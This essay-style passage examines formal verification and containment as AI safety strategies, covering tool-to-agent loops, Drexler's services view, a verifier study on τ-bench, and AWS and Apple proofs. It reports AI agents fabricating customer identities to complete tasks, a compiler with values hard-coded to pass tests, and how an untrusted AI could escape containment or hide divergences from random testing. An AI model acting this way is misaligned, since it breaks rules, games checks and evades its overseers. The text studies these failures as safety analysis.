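A theorem prover should be easier to contain than most agents. The models in *h1* only needed to edit a file, search a mathematical library and test fragments of proofs, all of which can run on a computer with no network connection. A general coding agent often needs to download other people's software and test its programs on live services, and it could escape through any of these connections.

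### How a tool becomes an agent

Containing an AI does not control what people do with its answers. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but denies that it could replace work on AI safety. One of his reasons is that "tool AI", which only answers requests, is unstable. Once a company releases such a tool, someone will ask it what action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program can then send the commands, report the result to the tool and ask again, and he thinks this trivial loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent.

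*h1* is a loop of this kind. It turned models that people use to answer questions into provers that could work on one problem for up to 95 hours. Someone could connect the same models to a robot instead of Lean.

The argument seems weaker for an AI that knows only mathematics, which couldn't say what a robot should do. But its users could supply the missing knowledge as a formal world model. They could then ask for a list of actions

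*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ

and a proof that, in the model, those actions lead from the present state to some goal. In the water tank, suppose an open valve adds exactly 3 centimetres a minute. If the users ask for commands that raise the level from 80 centimetres to more than 100, the prover can answer "open" seven times without knowing what water is.

A prover that can find a safe plan can also find a harmful one if asked. Better world models, including those that guaranteed safe AI needs, would make both kinds of plan easier to find. Limiting what the AI learns protects people from the AI's own aims, but they also need to control who can query it.

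### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, is more hopeful about tools. In a talk that Effective Altruism published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described "comprehensive AI services", a range of AI products that together could do almost anything. The technology base as a whole would have this general ability without being an agent. Some products would be agents, but they would not be central. His technical report of the same name traces the usual picture of superintelligence as a single goal-directed mind to idealized models of human decision makers.

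On this view, Hatfield-Dodds's loop does create an agent, but only to do a task that somebody gave it. A company could ask one service to design a bridge and another to look for faults in the design, and neither would need any aims beyond its task. This is a good reply to the claim that useful AI must become a single agent with goals of its own, but it doesn't deal with people who write harmful loops on purpose. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, finds that services could be safer and easier to control, but worries about misuse and notes that some researchers still fear a superintelligent agent.

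Today's AI industry only partly fits Drexler's picture. Companies do sell AI for separate tasks, but many of these products run on the same few general models. Such products are limited by the tools and instructions around the model, not by the model's knowledge, so if those limits fail, the company is running a general AI.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that we base our intuitions about intelligence on minds that evolved, and that AI's different origin changes what we should expect. He is right that nothing in the training of a prover resembles natural selection for survival. But language models learn from human writing, and the insecure-code experiments suggest that they pick up human-like characters from it, including bad ones.

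### Where confinement can work

Confinement is easiest to defend in pure mathematics, where most mistakes are harmless. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 problems that a public collection listed as open. It settled eight and revealed that several formal statements didn't match the intended problems. The collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, for instance, lacked a condition, so the system could disprove it. A mathematician can correct such a statement, but a bank might discover an error in its login system's specification only after a theft. Some correct theorems would still be dangerous. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break much of today's encryption, and a proof would only confirm that the method worked. People can reduce this risk by choosing the questions themselves.

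Software with clear boundaries is defensible too, for the reasons that led ARIA to start with cybersecurity. Dalrymple says cyberattacks are the only kind of attack people can fundamentally defend against. But a prover that fails to show that a program is secure may find an attack instead, which its operators would have to keep secret until someone fixed the program.

For hardware, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that need little modelling. Their examples include AI chips that work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time or respond to a remote switch. These rules are short enough for people to read, and the circuit design can be proven to follow them. Engineers would still have to test the manufactured chip against tampering.

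Dalrymple also thinks it fortunate that many well-defined problems are in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and drug manufacturing. Parts of these systems suit confinement. An AI could design a circuit breaker's control program and prove that it always cuts the power above a certain current, and the program would then run without the AI. Deciding which neighbourhoods should lose power in a heatwave is different, because the right answer depends on who lives there and what they will do without power.

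## Can verified systems compete with unconstrained ones?

A company that lets its AI design only circuit breakers has to compete with companies that let theirs run the whole grid. If most customers prefer the unconstrained products, the danger from them remains even if the confined AI is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that solving the technical problem isn't enough unless the whole world adopts the solution, but they think guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with systems without guarantees.

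Partial adoption reduces the risk of some accidents. Suppose ten companies each run an AI with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a regional blackout. If nine of them switch to a design that can't cause one, the yearly chance of at least one blackout falls from 9.6% to 1%. But if the tenth company's AI can do more, customers may leave the other nine companies for it, and that AI would run most of the grids.

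In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he doesn't think explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is happy to use explicit software where it does perform better, but he expects a "residual" of other tasks whose risks people will have to handle in some other way.

His objection is strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with ordinary code. It is weaker against a design that keeps the network and checks each of its actions, because the network loses none of its ability. Such a design stays competitive if the checks take little time and compute and rarely block useful work.

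Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the extra cost of safety, or "safety tax", would fall over time. Developers have to repeat safety tests for each new AI, but they can reuse specifications and verification tools. Suppose the tools cost $1 billion to develop and $5 million to apply to each system, while thorough testing costs $30 million per system. Verification then becomes cheaper in total after 40 systems. But if AI changes the world so much that the world model needs replacing every few years, developers will have to pay much of the initial cost again.

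### What 5 to 12% of GDP leaves out

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write a specification with a unique solution. He added that this is a lot, but far less than unrestricted AI could offer.

The figure is his own guess. It depends on people being able to reliably audit what counts as a hazard in each task and having time to write all the specifications, with perhaps fifty tiebreakers each. Using AI for these tasks also requires a container that a superintelligence can't escape.

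A simple calculation shows why a government might not settle for this. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and a contained AI does 12% of the work at no cost. If the freed workers move to the other 88%, output rises by about 14%. If the AI does only 5% of the work, the lower estimate, output rises by about 5%. A rival whose unconstrained AI does half the work doubles its output. Real economies can shift towards whatever becomes cheap, so the contained AI might add more than this, but the rival would benefit from the same effect.

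Dalrymple's estimate also leaves out a lot of verified work. Many different operating systems could meet the same specification, so writing one has no unique answer unless people add tiebreakers. Anyone willing to accept whichever version the AI proves correct could use the AI for more of the economy, but would then have to worry about what it did with the choices left to it.

### The verifier tax

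*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a verifier can block an agent's actions. The study used τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. The agent changes bookings or orders for a simulated customer and must follow written rules, such as confirming the customer's identity first.

The researchers gave 165 tasks to two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest design, the model acted directly. The second design added a planning step and a verifier that could reject an action and request another. The third also gave the verifier the company's rules. Each model attempted every task three times under each design, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table compares the first and third designs. A safe success is a task the agent completed without breaking any rules.

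| Model and setting | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that with GPT-OSS-20B as the agent in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking actions the agent proposed, but the agent almost never finished a task safely. The designs with a verifier also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine computing cost.

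Overall success hardly changed with the verifier, and safe success was already close to zero without it, so these results don't show that verification stops agents from doing useful work. With the verifier, the agents used far more compute and became only slightly safer.

The verifier was weak. It was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, rather than a formal checker. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one by default, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a verifier. The verifier must therefore have approved most of the violations that got through.

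More than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the simulated shop involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at ZIP code 12345. The shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that didn't come from an earlier step in the session. The rule is easy to state formally, and checking it would take almost no compute.

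Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one unreplicated study. They attribute the low rate of safe success to agents finding other unsafe routes. Sah and colleagues put more emphasis on agents failing to find a permitted way to finish after a rejection. Larger models may recover better, but the study didn't test any.

A formal gate did better in *SAGE* (2026). The gate blocks an action whose preconditions aren't met, such as putting a cup into a closed cupboard. Across four models and 38 tasks, it stopped 206 such actions without using any tokens. For a planner with no other safeguards, the share of successful steps rose by 10.7 percentage points. Planners that were already more structured showed no significant change.

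The two studies differ in what their rules forbid as well as in how they enforce them. An agent gains nothing from trying to put a cup into a closed cupboard, so blocking the attempt doesn't hurt its performance, but inventing a customer's identity did help an agent finish its task. Verification is therefore likely to reduce performance most when breaking a rule helps the agent, which is also when competitors have the most reason to do without it.

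### Where proofs already pay

Some companies already use verified software because it helps their business. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a program that decides whether to allow each request to its services, and it handles more than a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS spent four years replacing this program with a verified version. AWS switched over in 2024 without incident, and the new program is three times as fast.

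Engineers can try bolder improvements when they can prove that the new code still gives the same answers, although a proof can't make a program faster by itself. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports a gain of only 50%, though its size is uncertain. According to the same article, engineers used to update the index of the company's storage service three or four times a year because any change was risky. With a formal specification, they could release improvements every one or two months.

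Cryptography shows similar gains. *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that a verified version of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier ones on AWS's Graviton processors. In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its own ML-KEM code and for a related signature method. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps and still assume that the compiler is correct, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple turned to math to defend against next gen attacks*.

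AWS now also sells computing protected by a verified part of its hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on a shared computer. Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs establish that no unauthorized party can read or change a customer's private data. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly. AWS says they run to more than 330,000 lines, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*.

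Most of these figures come from the companies that make the products, which have an interest in favourable comparisons. They also had good reason to start with the easiest cases. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* points out that cryptographic routines have unusually clear specifications and depend on very little other code. These routines also run so often that the effort of a proof is tiny per use. AWS's authorization program handles a billion requests a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ a year.

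That program had another advantage, because its specification was to do what the old program did. The first specification still missed some unusual cases, which engineers found by running both programs on live requests. They tried eight versions before the two programs agreed on 10¹⁵ requests. Engineers couldn't make this comparison for an AI doing something new, because it would have no old version.

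Companies can also save money by proving less. According to Lean's developers, AWS verifies a model about a tenth the size of Cedar, another authorization system, and then compares the model with the real program on millions of random inputs. This is a sensible compromise for ordinary bugs. It is less reassuring if an untrusted AI wrote the program, because the AI could make the program differ from the model only on an input that random testing would almost never try.

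### AI makes both kinds of software cheaper

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for some proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little human guidance. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. According to AI Engineer (2026), the conversion took about a week and the proof has 32,000 lines. The theorem covers only files smaller than 1 gibibyte, a limit that the plain-language requirement didn't mention. The optimized version that users would want was still unfinished.

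Unverified software has become cheaper as well. De Moura reports that Anthropic used parallel agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux, but nobody has proved it correct, and de Moura says it contains values hard-coded only to pass the tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, a security company whose AI agents write, test and release its software. People write the specifications and choose the test scenarios, but nobody reviews the code.

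De Moura is the chief architect of Lean, so he has a stake in verification succeeding. He argues that verification will stop being a burden once AI can write verified software as easily as unverified software. He may soon be right about compression and cryptography. But Hatfield-Dodds's objection is about tasks that machine learning does well and explicit software doesn't, and many of those tasks have no specification to verify a system against.

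The price gap between verified and unconstrained AI can shrink while the gap in what they can do grows. Suppose AI can do 20% of a company's tasks today, and half of those have a specification that people trust. Verifying the work triples its price. A few years later, verification adds only 10% to the price. Unconstrained AI can now do 70% of the company's tasks, but only 20% of the company's tasks have a trusted specification. A company that insists on proofs then pays almost the same as its rivals for the work it can verify, but the share of tasks that only its rivals can give to AI has grown from 10% to 50%.

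Nobody has measured these shares, and AI that wrote good specifications could increase the share that people can verify. Some tasks would still be very hard to verify. A company can prove that its payroll software never pays anyone twice, but it can't write down everything it wants from a negotiator or a chief executive. Those jobs also give an AI much more influence over people than payroll does, so a failure of its trained values would matter more.

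### Changing the incentives

Dalrymple and colleagues think that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, and that tests alone shouldn't be enough. If every competitor has to provide a guarantee, providing one is no longer a disadvantage. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

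Existing law doesn't necessarily require formal proofs. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, but it doesn't prescribe a proof. AWS says it verified its authorization program so that it could change the program safely, and Apple says it wanted high assurance before using new encryption on all its devices. Neither company presents its proofs as a response to a law on AI.

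Liability could make developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose verification costs a company $50 million and would prevent a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for it would choose verification. But a company worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million and skipping verification is cheaper. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because the damage would far exceed what the company could pay, and the worst of them might leave nobody to sue.

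Compulsory insurance would partly solve this. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million. If verification reduced the risk from 1% to 0.2%, the premium could fall to about $20 million, which would save the company more than the proof cost. But the insurer would have to estimate the remaining 0.2%, most of which would come from possible mistakes in the specification and the world model. New kinds of AI would have no claims history to base that estimate on. Also, no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

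Governments could also encourage verification through their own purchasing. An agency could require verified isolation when it rents cloud computing, and now that one supplier sells it, others would have a reason to follow. This would work well for components that already have a good specification. An agency that wanted a proof for an AI that advises ministers would first have to specify what the proof should establish.

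All these measures apply only within a country's borders, and a country that adopted them alone might fear falling behind. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates would help countries reach an agreement even if they don't trust each other. They point out that several nuclear treaties succeeded partly because each side could verify that the other wasn't diverting its nuclear activities to military use.

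But a certificate covers only the system a country chooses to show, so it can't prove that the country isn't running another, unconstrained AI elsewhere. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for every computing centre large enough to run one, and Dalrymple himself no longer expects the major powers to agree to restrain one another.
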